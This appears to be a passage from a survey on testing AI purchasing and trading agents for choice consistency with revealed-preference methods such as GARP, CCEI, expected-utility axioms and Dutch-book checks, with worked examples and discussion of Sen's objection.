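PriceBench shows the rooms in both orders, which provides a simple consistency check, though it doesn't test for cycles. Five small models almost always took the first option. On the two-room tasks, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first room 94% of the time in the original order and 92% in the reversed order. It must therefore have switched rooms in at least 86% of the tasks when only the order changed, which no strict ranking of the rooms can explain.

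The logit model tended to predict the choices of more capable models better, which Kireyev describes as greater consistency. This is slightly different from consistency in the GARP sense, because an agent can follow a stable ordering that the logit model doesn't capture. For instance, it might care about free breakfast only in hotels far from restaurants. Another of his results is a warning for GARP tests, because several models found rooms slightly above the lowest price range more attractive than the cheapest ones, apparently taking a very low price as a sign of poor quality.

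*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports over 80,000 trials with 17 models. The agents browsed pages in a simulated online shop and put one of two products in the cart. The researchers used their software, ABxLab, to change prices, ratings and sales messages before the agent saw the page, and measured how sensitive the agents' choices were to each of these features.

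Being cheaper raised GPT-5's probability of choosing a product by about 25 percentage points when the two products had different ratings, and by 76 points when the ratings were equal. Many models showed the same pattern, and Cherep and colleagues suggest that the agents look at ratings first and use price to decide between products with similar ratings. They describe the agents as strongly biased because 30 human participants responded much less to the same features.

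That description is questionable for price. In the main experiment, the researchers gave the agents no information about the user's tastes, and a principal would normally want an agent to choose the cheaper of two equally rated products. Ranking products strictly by rating and then by price also produces a complete and transitive ordering, so an agent that followed this rule would pass a menu test. The effects of position are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of choosing a product changed by about 90 percentage points when that product was the first one viewed.

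### Seller messages as hidden price changes

A sales message can affect an agent's choice without changing the product or its price. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this effect in money. They showed agents two closely matched products and added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them. They raised the price of that product in steps, up to 26%, until the agent chose it only half the time. The audit covers seven models and 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines.

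The price increases needed to offset six of the messages ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Comparisons at equal prices didn't reveal these differences in strength, because the agents chose the product with the message at least 95% of the time for all six. The audit uses price to measure sellers' influence on the agents. It doesn't show that every response was irrational, since a claim that thousands of customers chose a product could be useful information.

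Other messages carried no extra information. For example, one product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. This difference in wording had one of the largest effects on the price that agents would accept.

Such messages can make an agent fail GARP. Suppose a message is worth 21% of the price to the agent, and two otherwise identical pairs of headphones, A and B, normally cost $100. When A has the message, the agent might buy A for $120 even though B costs $100. If the message then moves to B and the prices swap, the agent might buy B for $120 even though A costs $100. These two purchases have a CCEI of 0.83. A tester should therefore keep sales messages fixed in the main test, then run the same budgets with the messages added to see how far the CCEI falls.

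### How the user describes the need

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether describing a purchase as a pleasure or as a practical task affects whether a model chooses a standard product or a premium one. The 140,000 trials covered 100 kinds of product and 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the description emphasised pleasure.

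This experiment measures sensitivity to context and price. In the ten models that the researchers could analyse in more detail, doubling the premium product's relative price lowered the agent's probability of choosing it by an average of 15 percentage points. The models responded to price in a sensible direction, even though the description changed their choices.

Some of these changes are reasonable. A user who calls a purchase a treat has told the agent something about their preferences. Sun and colleagues found that this kind of description had the largest effect, raising the rate of premium choices by 248% compared with an ordinary purchase.

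The effect of the payment method is harder to justify. The agent chose the premium product 36% more often when the user was paying with a gift card or credit than when the user was paying from a checking account, although the user would keep any unspent balance in both cases. This resembles Blow and Crawford's model of labelled income, in which a buyer treats money differently because of its source. A tester who mentions a gift card in some orders and a bank account in others could therefore cause violations that wouldn't occur with a fixed brief.

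### Competence at procurement

The procurement task in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) has a correct answer. The agent receives a budget and a list of deals on office equipment, and has to support as many workers as possible. Some deals require a minimum purchase, and others have an upfront fee plus a price per copy. Products in the same category can replace one another, but the agent needs products from every category.

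The agent doesn't know how effective each product is. It submits a purchase plan, learns how many workers the plan would support and tries again, up to 100 times. Its score is its best plan's result as a percentage of the best possible result within the budget. Newer models generally did better. In the hardest version, with 100 products, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 99.6% on average and found the best possible plan in 8 of 12 cases.

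The task tests competence, and its score is a poor measure of consistency. An agent can get a perfect score by finding the best plan after 99 contradictory ones, while one that submits the same poor plan 100 times gets a low score despite being perfectly consistent. The attempts also shouldn't go into one GARP test, because the agent learns about the products as it goes and has good reason to change its choices.

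A tester could add a consistency test by stopping the feedback after 100 attempts and giving the agent new prices and budgets. If its later choices fit one ordering but support few workers, the agent has probably learned the wrong values for the products. If they contradict each other, the problem is in how it chooses. Fish and colleagues recommend a similar combination for tasks without a correct answer. They report how reliably a model makes the same trade-off and how well it does on a version of the task with a single clear goal.

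### The search for a test in actual use

An October 2026 search of research preprints posted since June 2025 found no GARP test of a deployed procurement agent. The search didn't cover news or company reports, so a business may have run such a test privately or published it elsewhere. PrefGraph's procurement benchmark is on a related subject, but it tests a model's choices among office procedures, not purchases at varying prices.

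*Revealed Preference Dimension via Matrix Sign Rank* (2018) notes that some auctions in which bidders compete for combinations of items use GARP-type axioms as bidding rules, to discourage bidders from misrepresenting what they want. A procurement platform could run a similar check on an agent's orders before payment and have a person review any order that contradicts an earlier one. It would first have to confirm that both orders were for the same user, under the same brief and from the same account.

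## Testing trading and portfolio agents

A trading agent also chooses bundles at given prices, but its goods are payments that depend on which events happen. A state-contingent claim is an asset that pays $1 if a named event happens and nothing otherwise. If exactly one of the events must happen, a portfolio is a bundle of these claims, and a tester can run GARP on portfolios exactly as on bundles of coffee and tea.

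Andrews and Sarkar (2026) note in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that prediction markets commonly sell such claims directly, including some on stock returns. With ordinary securities, the tester has to construct the claims by combining assets. Suppose that next year brings either a boom or a recession. A share costs $1.70 and pays $3 in a boom and $1 in a recession, while a bond costs $0.90 and pays $1 either way. Buying half a share and selling half a bond pays $1 in a boom and nothing in a recession, so a boom claim costs $0.85 − $0.45 = $0.40. A recession claim must cost $0.50, because the two claims together pay the same as a $0.90 bond. When there are more possible events than independent assets, market prices don't determine the price of every claim, and it is easier to sell the agent the claims directly in a simulated market.

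### A bad purchase that GARP accepts

Suppose an agent knows that one of two equally likely events will happen, and it can buy claims that each pay $1 if a particular event happens. A claim on the first event costs $1, and a claim on the second costs $2. The agent spends $10 on 2 of the first and 4 of the second. Buying 4 of the first and 2 of the second would have given it the same even chance of $4 or $2 for only $8. It could have spent the other $2 on more of either claim, so it made a mistake whatever its attitude to risk.

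GARP doesn't detect this, because a single purchase can't violate it. More purchases may not help either, because an agent that spends its whole budget on the second claim at every price has a stable ordering, which ranks portfolios only by how much of that claim they hold. GARP treats the two claims as separate goods and doesn't use the odds or the fact that both claims pay in the same dollars.

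### Stricter tests

One portfolio stochastically dominates another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower, whatever the amount, and is higher for at least one amount. Dembo and colleagues explain that, with equally likely events, an agent respects dominance if its utility rises with every payoff and stays the same when payoffs swap places. The tester can therefore treat each portfolio and its rearrangements as equally good, then look for cycles as before. The $10 purchase now fails the test on its own, because it reveals a strict preference for one portfolio over its own rearrangement. The CCEI extends to this test, and here it is 0.8 because the rearranged portfolio cost 80% of the budget.

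Expected utility is a stricter requirement. An agent that maximises it has one utility function for money, multiplies the utility of each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. The two purchases below satisfy dominance, but no risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility would make both.

| Round | Prices of the two claims | Claims bought | Cost | Cost of the other round's portfolio |
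|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1, $2 | 5 and 4 | $13 | $12 |
| 2 | $2, $3 | 6 and 3 | $21 | $22 |

The two choices don't contradict each other, because the agent could not afford its round 1 portfolio in round 2. The agent also passes the dominance test, because every rearrangement of either portfolio was too expensive in both rounds. In round 1, when the second claim cost twice as much as the first, the agent kept its two payoffs nearly equal. But it gambled more in round 2, even though the second claim then cost only one and a half times as much as the first, which made a gamble on the first claim less attractive.

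An extra dollar is worth less to a risk-averse agent the more money the agent already has. The round 1 portfolio is the agent's best choice only if an extra dollar on top of $4 is worth twice as much as one on top of $5. An extra dollar on top of $3 must then be worth at least twice as much as one on top of $6, because $3 is less than $4 and $6 is more than $5. But the round 2 portfolio is the best choice only if the dollar on top of $3 is worth exactly one and a half times as much as the one on top of $6, so the two portfolios can't both be the agent's best choices.

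Subjective expected utility requires the agent to act on one fixed belief about the odds, but that belief doesn't have to match any known odds, and the tester doesn't need to know what it is. This test is stricter than GARP and more lenient than expected utility with known odds. The $10 purchase passes, for example, because an agent that puts an 80% chance on the second event, and whose utility is the logarithm of its payoff, would spend $8 on the second claim and $2 on the first, as this agent did. If the tester has announced even odds, the purchase is a mistake. Otherwise, it may only reflect the agent's opinion of the odds. The two purchases in the table fail even the subjective test, because the agent must hold the same belief in both rounds.

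### Echenique and Saito's axiom

The exact condition for subjective expected utility, with a dislike of risk or indifference to it, comes from a 2015 theorem by Echenique and Saito, which Andrews proposes to use on language models. The tester takes pairs of payoffs from anywhere in the record, with the larger payoff first in each pair. A collection of pairs counts only if it meets two balance conditions:

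- Each event appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones.
- Each round appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones.

For every pair, the tester divides the price of the claim with the larger payoff by the price of the claim with the smaller payoff, then multiplies these ratios together. The axiom requires that the product never exceed 1.

The reason is that, in a best portfolio, the price of each claim the agent buys times a multiplier equals the event's probability times the value of an extra dollar in that event. The multiplier is the value of one more dollar of budget in that round. The first balance condition cancels the probabilities, so the tester doesn't need to know them, and the second cancels the multipliers. This leaves only prices and the values of extra dollars. An extra dollar is never worth more at a larger payoff, so larger payoffs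 must on balance have lower prices.

In the example, the tester can pair the payoff of 6 in round 2 with the payoff of 5 in round 1, both from the first claim. The tester can then pair the 4 in round 1 with the 3 in round 2, both from the second claim. Each event and each round appears once among the larger payoffs and once among the smaller ones. The product is (2/1) × (2/3) = 4/3, which violates the axiom.

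Fifty rounds with three claims contain 150 payoffs and up to 11,175 pairs, which is too many to check every collection of pairs individually. A linear program can search all the collections at once. It gives each pair a weight of zero or more and maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of the price ratios, subject to the two balance conditions and a total weight of at most 1. The record satisfies the axiom if the maximum is zero and violates it if positive. In the example, a weight of one half on each pair gives a weighted sum of about 0.14.

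Andrews turns this into a score, E, by counting a pair only if the larger payoff is still larger after it is multiplied by a fraction e. E is the highest fraction at which the record passes. In the example, the pair of 6 and 5 stops counting at 5/6, and no violating collection balances without it, so E is about 0.83. Andrews proves that E equals 1 exactly when the axiom holds, so it doesn't share the CCEI's problem with ties. But E compares payoffs with one another and doesn't measure money, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean the agent wasted 17% of its budget and isn't comparable with a CCEI of 0.83.

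An agent can fail this test for good reasons. A client who might lose their job in a recession needs money more then. The basic axiom rules this out, but Echenique and Saito have a version that allows it. Many people also prefer known odds to unknown ones (ambiguity aversion), and Andrews notes that some principals may want this preference in an AI system.

Dembo and colleagues adapt an example by Daniel Ellsberg to portfolios. Of three events, the second has a known probability of one third, and the other two share the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. For example, an agent might face prices of $1, $2 and $3 for claims on the three events and buy 3, 4 and 2 claims for $17. The first and third prices then swap, and it buys 2, 4 and 3 claims, again for $17. Neither portfolio was affordable in the other round, so the choices satisfy GARP.

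In the first round, however, the agent could have bought 4, 3 and 2 claims for $16. Rejecting that bundle makes sense only if the agent thinks the first event is less likely than the second, and so has a probability below one third. By the same reasoning, its choice in the second round puts the third event below one third. The first and third events can't both be below one third, because their probabilities add up to two thirds. No single belief fits both purchases, but an agent that is wary of unknown odds could sensibly make both.

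### How people score

Dembo and colleagues applied these tests to data in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets with three claims. As in the Ellsberg example, the participants knew the probability of only one event. The researchers calculated a CCEI for each standard.

| Standard | Share of people scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GARP | at least 75% |
| Dominance, with beliefs about the unknown odds free to vary between choices | 68% |
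| Dominance, with all three events equally likely | 45% |
| Expected utility, with all three events equally likely | 29% |

On average, no other fixed belief about the odds fitted the participants' choices much better than equal odds, so assuming equal odds did not put them at a disadvantage. A participant could score high on GARP and still fit expected utility poorly. One, who nearly always bought equal amounts of the two claims with unknown odds, scored 0.94 on GARP but 0.66 on expected utility. Another spent the same amount on every claim and scored at least 0.99 on both. A simple rule can therefore be enough to pass the strictest test, and the proportional split that may explain GPT-3.5's risk choices would pass it too.

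A second experiment repeated the first with 168 people who knew that all three events were equally likely. Their scores on GARP and expected utility were about the same, but the reasons for the shortfall differed. With known odds, most of it came from breaking GARP or choosing dominated portfolios, and the expected utility test added relatively little. In the first experiment, where the odds were unknown, 80 of the 154 people lost more between the flexible dominance test and expected utility than they had lost up to the dominance test, so sensitivity to unknown odds mattered more for them than inconsistency did.

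To check whether random mistakes could produce this pattern, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who make unsystematic errors and matched them with real participants on the equal-odds dominance score. Allowing beliefs to vary raised the real participants' scores more than the simulated ones'. Someone testing an AI agent could run both versions of the experiment, with the odds announced in one and partly withheld in the other.

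Andrews found no revealed preference test of subjective expected utility on language-model data as of August 2026, and a brief search in October found none published since. Buchanan and Foster tested portfolio choices, but they used menus without budgets or named events. They caution that the risk preferences they estimate may not describe a model's behaviour in other settings. Andrews also cites 2026 work by Tak and colleagues, who found that language models show ambiguity aversion and that they widely violate the axioms of expected utility, though less so when they reason for longer.

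### Betting against a model's forecasts

More evidence exists on the beliefs behind a portfolio. A Dutch book is a set of bets, at a forecaster's stated odds, that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits those odds. His theorem gives a test of consistency for forecasts, as Afriat's does for purchases.

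Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 language models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return. They asked 14 related questions about each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question in a separate session. A linear program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

In one set of answers, a model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 78.33%. A trader could buy $1 contracts on the first two events for a total of 78.33 cents and sell the model a $1 contract on the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1% of the $3 in stakes.

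The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stakes for GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers used for most of their experiments, and 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. The profits are hypothetical, since nobody could trade at these odds. They also reflect both stable contradictions and ordinary variation between sessions.

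GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days. This matters for a portfolio agent because diversification depends on how assets move together. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Telling the model how to count past returns also made it much less coherent, but giving it the finished counts made it more coherent.

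*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses simpler checks. It asks for the probability of the same event in different words, of two events where one includes the other, and of an event and its opposite. It records only whether a Dutch book exists, because a trader can increase the winnings from one without limit by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar get a graded score by capping the total stake.

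According to Andrews's summary, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper point out in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025) that Dutch books can exploit language models' incoherent probabilities and that money pumps can exploit the models' cyclical preferences. Their correction adjusts a model's outputs after the model produces them, without retraining it.

The software can make such an adjustment by replacing the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. Andrews and Sarkar show that their profit measure equals the largest change this requires in any single probability. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by 1.1 removes the Dutch book. The software needs all the related forecasts and a description of how the events are connected, so it can't help an agent that makes each forecast in isolation. Cyclical preferences are harder to repair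 because the software has to change at least one of the agent's choices, and consistency alone doesn't determine which.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must give incoherent probabilities and have cyclical preferences. Even if that is right, the size of the problem still matters when choosing a trading agent, because it varied about a hundredfold among the 15 models.

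### Investment biases in twelve models

*Behavioral Economics of AI* tests whether AI models make mistakes that people typically make. It covers twelve models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3, and asks each one 16 questions from psychology experiments 100 times. In one, the model is told it has received $1,000 and can take either another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. It is then told it has received $2,000 and can either lose $500 for certain or take an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between a certain $1,500 in total and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

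The larger, newer models gave mostly rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, but often shared people's biases on questions about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions and mostly human-like on five of the six preference questions. A model that forecasts well can therefore still treat equivalent gambles differently. The paper's standard of rationality differs slightly from consistency. In the example, only the certain option counts as rational, although an agent that gambled both times would be just as consistent.

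In a task closer to a portfolio agent's work, six of the models looked at price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. In the larger models, the amount invested depended more on how visually striking the past returns were, as it does in people. Testers can check a current agent for this effect by giving it the same budgets with and without a chart.

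Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. Adding a summary of well-known human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers to three of the questions by about 29%. All twelve models are well behind those of late 2026, so these figures justify running the same checks on newer agents but can't be used to predict their scores.

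### What live trading adds

News can make a sensible agent fail GARP. Suppose that on Monday the two claims cost $1 and $2, and the agent spends $10 on 2 of the first and 4 of the second. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and it buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second. On each day the other day's portfolio would have cost $8, so the purchases violate GARP with a CCEI of 0.8. But if the agent put an 80% chance on the second event on Monday, and overnight news convinced it that the first event had an 80% chance, both purchases were optimal with logarithmic utility. An agent's ordering of portfolios depends on its beliefs as well as its tastes, and a GARP test assumes that both stay fixed. Prices often move because of news, so the price changes that would help the test detect inconsistent choices in a trading log tend to come when beliefs are changing too.

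A tester who announces the odds can vary them between rounds and still test expected utility by dividing each claim's price by its announced probability. With the odds above, the adjusted prices are 5 and 2.5 on Monday, and 2.5 and 5 on Tuesday. On both days the agent bought 4 of the claim with the lower adjusted price and 2 of the other, so its choices were consistent with expected utility. Using the agent's own stated probabilities is riskier. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which language models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices.

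A large order can also change the price. If sellers offer 100 shares at $10 and another 100 at $10.10, an agent that buys all 200 pays $10.05 on average, but it could have bought 100 for $10 each. To work out what other portfolios would have cost, the tester needs the full list of offers at the time of the trade.

An agent that holds assets has a budget equal to their market value plus its cash, and it can always keep what it has. Each trade therefore reveals a preference for the new portfolio over the old one. Suppose an agent pays a $5 fee to switch from one fund to another. The next day, with no news and no price changes, it pays $5 to switch back. It now has its original holdings and $10 less. No stable preference ordering in which more is better can explain both trades. A tester who left out the fees would see two swaps of equal value and treat them as ties, which GARP allows.

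Short selling means selling an asset the seller doesn't own. Without it, an agent that trades the share and bond described earlier can't arrange to receive more in a recession than in a boom. GARP still works, because it compares only portfolios the agent bought under the same restriction. The dominance test also uses rearranged portfolios, so the tester has to leave out any the agent couldn't have built.

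Some agents also decide when to pay money out to a client. Gauthier (2024), in *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency*, tests households whose savings carry over from one period to the next. He splits the overall score into the CCEI and an index of how well a household sticks to its spending plan. The averages for 494 households were 0.96 and 0.84, so changes of plan accounted for most of the shortfall. The same split could show whether an agent that manages withdrawals makes contradictory purchases or keeps changing its plan.

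A simulated market lets the tester hold these things fixed:

- Give the agent the same briefing in every round, with no news, and either state the odds or say which ones are unknown.
- Start each round in a new session, with cash and no holdings.
- Quote prices that don't react to orders, charge no fees and allow no short sales.
- Tell the agent that one round, drawn at random at the end, will count. People in the experiments that Dembo and colleagues analysed received their payment this way.

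Three claims and 50 budgets are enough for a first test, as they are for a purchasing agent. After scoring the agent on GARP, dominance and expected utility, the tester can repeat the budgets with one complication added at a time, such as a headline, a trading fee or an existing portfolio. The headline should be unrelated to the events, so that it gives the agent no reason to change its beliefs.

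## What a pass or a failure shows, and how violations can be reduced

An agent can pass GARP by following a rule that ignores what the goods are for, such as spending a fixed share of the budget on each good. Suppose the office agent always spends 60% of its $50 on coffee and 40% on tea. When coffee costs $10 a kilo and tea $20, it buys 3 kg of coffee and 1 kg of tea. When the prices swap, it buys 1.5 kg of coffee and 2 kg of tea. These choices pass GARP because the second purchase would have cost $55 at the first prices and the first would have cost $70 at the second prices, both over budget.

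### Why fixed shares always pass

Suppose the agent spends a positive share aᵢ of its budget m on each good i, so it buys xᵢ = aᵢm/pᵢ. Now give every bundle y the utility U(y) = a₁ ln y₁ + … + a_K ln y_K, which is the logarithm of what economists call a Cobb–Douglas utility function. For any other bundle y,

U(y) − U(x) = Σ aᵢ ln(yᵢ/xᵢ) ≤ ln(Σ aᵢyᵢ/xᵢ) = ln(p·y/m).

The inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The last step uses aᵢ/xᵢ = pᵢ/m. If y cost no more than the budget, the right-hand side is at most zero, so y has no more utility than x. If y cost less than the budget, it has strictly less. Utility therefore never rises along a chain of revealed preferences, and it falls at each strict step. A chain with a strict step can't return to where it started, so GARP holds at all prices, for any number of goods.

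The rule also passes Chen and colleagues' check on price response. With two goods, the ratio of the quantities is x₁/x₂ = (a₁/a₂)(p₂/p₁), so when coffee's relative price doubles, its relative quantity halves. The rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity is therefore −1, even though the agent always spends the same share of its budget on each good.

### What to check after a pass

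The size of the price response is more informative than its direction. On a plot of the logarithm of relative quantity against the logarithm of relative price, an agent that spends fixed shares of its budget produces a straight line with a slope of −1. Under the utility function that Chen and colleagues fitted, the slope is −1/(1 − ρ). Their estimates of ρ for GPT-3.5 are near 0.5, which implies a slope of about −2 and is evidence against fixed shares. The estimates don't rule out other simple rules, such as splitting the points in proportion to the units that each point buys.

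A slope of −1 doesn't prove that the agent ignores the goods either, since some buyers do want to spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. Testing the agent on new goods can settle this if the sensible choice is obvious. Suppose a workshop uses one nut with every bolt and has $60 to spend, with bolts at $1 and nuts at $2. It should buy 20 of each. An agent that always splits its money equally buys 30 bolts and 15 nuts, which leaves 15 bolts without a nut. If the two goods are identical bottles of water at $1 and $2, a sensible agent buys 60 of the cheaper ones, while the equal split gets only 45 bottles.

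Changing the wording of a budget problem can show whether the agent's spending shares depend on the goods or on how they are presented. If the agent spends 60% on coffee when coffee is listed first and 60% on tea when tea is listed first, it is choosing by position. Andrews suggests writing each budget problem in formal terms, producing several descriptions of it, and combining the answers to all of them in one record. Violations caused by paraphrasing then count against the model.

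A pass also says little about budgets far from those in the test. *GARP-EFM* reports that Varian showed in 1982 how to use GARP to predict which bundles a consistent buyer might choose at new prices. Suppose an agent has split $50 equally between coffee and tea at the two sets of prices above, and now has $60 when both cost $15 a kilo. Its earlier orders would each cost $56.25 now, so its new order will be strictly preferred to both. To stay consistent, it must not choose an order it could have afforded before, so it must spend more than a quarter and less than three quarters of its money on coffee. With $600, it could divide the money in any way, or even spend it all on tea, and still be consistent, because it could not have afforded any of those orders before.

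Many utility functions still fit the choices within the tested range, and the user might reject all of them. Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that language models don't always follow the personas they are given, especially when these involve uncommon preferences. A tester can check for this by running the same budgets under two briefs, one for an office that drinks almost only tea and one for an office that drinks almost only coffee. If the agent is consistent under both but buys much the same baskets, its ordering doesn't come from the user.

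### Finding the cause of a failure

A failure shows that no single ordering fits the recorded prices and choices, but the agent's preferences may not be at fault. It makes sense to check the record before drawing conclusions about the agent:

1. Look for recording and arithmetic errors. Recalculate every total and compare the saved choices with the agent's original answers. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, print an example in which Qwen3 8B had to choose between $20 and $30. Its reasoning ended in favour of "Indifferent", but its answer was the $30. A program that reads the choice from the reasoning would record a tie. If the record is correct, show the agent the total cost of each basket and repeat the orders.
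2. Check whether the agent misread the prices. Ask it to restate them, then run GARP again with the prices it gives. If the record now passes, the agent may have an ordering that it applied to the wrong prices.
3. Compare the briefs, including their tone and any role they assign. Tak and colleagues found that when a prompt told Qwen3 4B to act afraid, it almost stopped gambling, while an angry version took some gambles worth less on average than the sure payment. Evidence on roles is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that demographic personas didn't affect GPT-3.5's consistency, but Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles substantially reduced GARP compliance.
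4. Separate the orders by principal, since a log that pools users can fail even if the agent served each of them consistently.
5. List the rules that the agent had to follow and the orders that it refused to place. A rule can make an option unavailable even when the agent can afford it.
6. Find out whether the agent can rank the options at all.
7. If none of these explains the violation, repeat the orders in the cycle in new sessions. A contradiction that persists is a real inconsistency.

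Even a persistent inconsistency may occur only under certain conditions. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models chose between moral principles in 12 sets of short scenarios, which differed in severity and presentation order. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, the choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. The model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time in only eight combinations. GPT-5.2 had a ranking in ten sets, but no model had one in all 12. A tester who finds this pattern in a purchasing agent should look for the task feature that changes the agent's ordering.

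### Sen's objection

Checking for rules and changed briefs requires information that isn't in the choices themselves. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

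*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest can take the last apple or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing, which violates the weak and strong axioms, though there is nothing odd about her behaviour.

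In the other example, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance offers cocaine as well, the person stays at home, because the extra option reveals something about the host. An agent can learn about an online seller in the same way. It might buy headphones until the seller also lists obviously fake designer watches, and then buy nothing, because the new listing is a good reason to doubt the headphones.

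For rules such as the dinner guest's, Bossert and Suzumura propose removing the forbidden options from each menu before running the test. A choice then reveals a preference only over the options the rule allowed. They prove that the remaining choices fit a complete and transitive ordering exactly when the choices meet a modified version of Richter's condition for menus. Under this condition, if a permitted option on a menu is revealed preferred, directly or through a chain, to every permitted option on that menu, it must be among those chosen.

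Suppose an agent's principal has told it never to book the most expensive flight. When it is offered a morning flight at $100 and a noon flight at $150, it has to book the morning flight, so that booking isn't evidence of which flight it prefers. When an evening flight at $200 is added, it can book either the morning or the noon flight, and it books noon. Both bookings fit an ordering that ranks noon above morning.

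With budgets, the tester can remove the baskets that a rule forbids, but must also reconsider which preferences are strict. Suppose the office can store at most 5 kg, and the agent rejects a 5 kg basket that would have left $10 unspent. Normally this would show a strict preference, because the $10 could have bought more goods on top of the rejected basket. Here the office had no room for more, so unless the principal values the unspent money, the purchase shows only a weak preference for the basket the agent bought.

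A refusal can also follow from a rule. Bossert and Suzumura recall another of Sen's examples, in which a reader might choose the government's newspaper when several are on sale but boycott it when the government has banned the rest. An agent told to get competing quotes may likewise refuse to order from a sole supplier. The tester should then record "no order" as the choice instead of dropping the observation. Buchanan and Foster's completeness index is the probability that a model chooses one of the options offered. A low index suggests that the record is missing choices, but a high one shows only that the model answers, since it could pick a letter without having any preference.

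### Redescribing the options, and what it costs

The tea example needs a different solution, because no rule forbids the person to go. The usual reply is that the menu describes the options too crudely. "Tea" could mean tea in a house where people use cocaine or tea in a house where they presumably don't. If a person ranks the second kind of tea above staying at home, and staying at home above the first kind, they can sensibly make both choices. Similarly, taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

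If testers can redescribe options without limit, however, no agent can fail. If each option's description includes the whole menu, as in "noon, when evening is also available", no option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. A tester could likewise treat coffee bought in week 1 and coffee bought in week 2 as different goods. Forbidding options creates the same problem, because any record passes if the rules forbid everything the agent didn't choose. Bossert and Suzumura's method accepts any set of rules, but they don't claim that every such set is desirable.

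To keep the test meaningful, the tester should take the rules and relevant distinctions from the principal's brief and write them down before seeing the choices. An explanation proposed afterwards should predict new choices. For example, if politeness explains why a guest left the last apple, the guest should also leave the last pear but take one when there are two.

Such a rule can be hard to get right. In 1996, Baigent and Gaertner tried to express this kind of politeness as a rule against taking the uniquely best item. Bossert and Suzumura object that when the basket holds one apple and one orange, it isn't clearly polite to take the fruit one likes less, because the other guests may prefer that one.

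Sen is right that we can't tell from choices alone whether an agent is consistent. This is less of a problem for a purchasing agent than for a dinner guest, because the principal can state the objective and the rules in advance. If the principal specifies that only the quantity and quality of the coffee matter, a change in the order of the listings doesn't justify contradictory choices.

### When an agent cannot rank two options

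An agent with incomplete preferences may consider neither of two baskets better without considering them equally good. Suppose it can compare two baskets only when one contains at least as much of both drinks. Then it can't rank 1 kg of coffee and 2 kg of tea against 3 kg of coffee and 1 kg of tea. If it picks arbitrarily between such baskets, its orders can violate GARP even though it never buys a basket when it could have afforded more of both drinks.

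A small improvement helps to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank two baskets. The tester finds two baskets that the agent picks about equally often, then adds 100 g of coffee to one of them. An indifferent agent should now almost always choose the larger basket. If the agent still picks each about half the time, it probably can't rank them, or it didn't notice the addition. Offering it a choice between the original basket and the enlarged one should show which explanation is right.

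Bossert and Suzumura's results include a weaker condition for such agents. It allows gaps in the ranking but forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference. Suzumura proved in 1976 that the gaps can be filled to give a complete ordering if and only if the ranking meets this condition. For a purchasing agent, the natural way to fill them is to ask the principal how to trade one good against the other.

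### Do rational-choice standards suit language models?

Some researchers reject the idea that an agent's choices should fit a single preference ordering. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that rational agents must maximise expected utility and that researchers should design or analyse AI systems on that basis. It argues that developers can build tool-like systems with locally coherent preferences that no utility function represents, and that such systems should follow norms specific to their task, context or role. Andrews acknowledges that applying rational-choice frameworks to language models is disputed.

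Tak and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Models that don't reason before answering often break basic axioms, so the paper calls their use in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded". But this standard can be awkward to apply. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3 8B's reasoning wavered between $20 and $30 on the grounds that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money, so it is unclear whose preferences its answer expressed.

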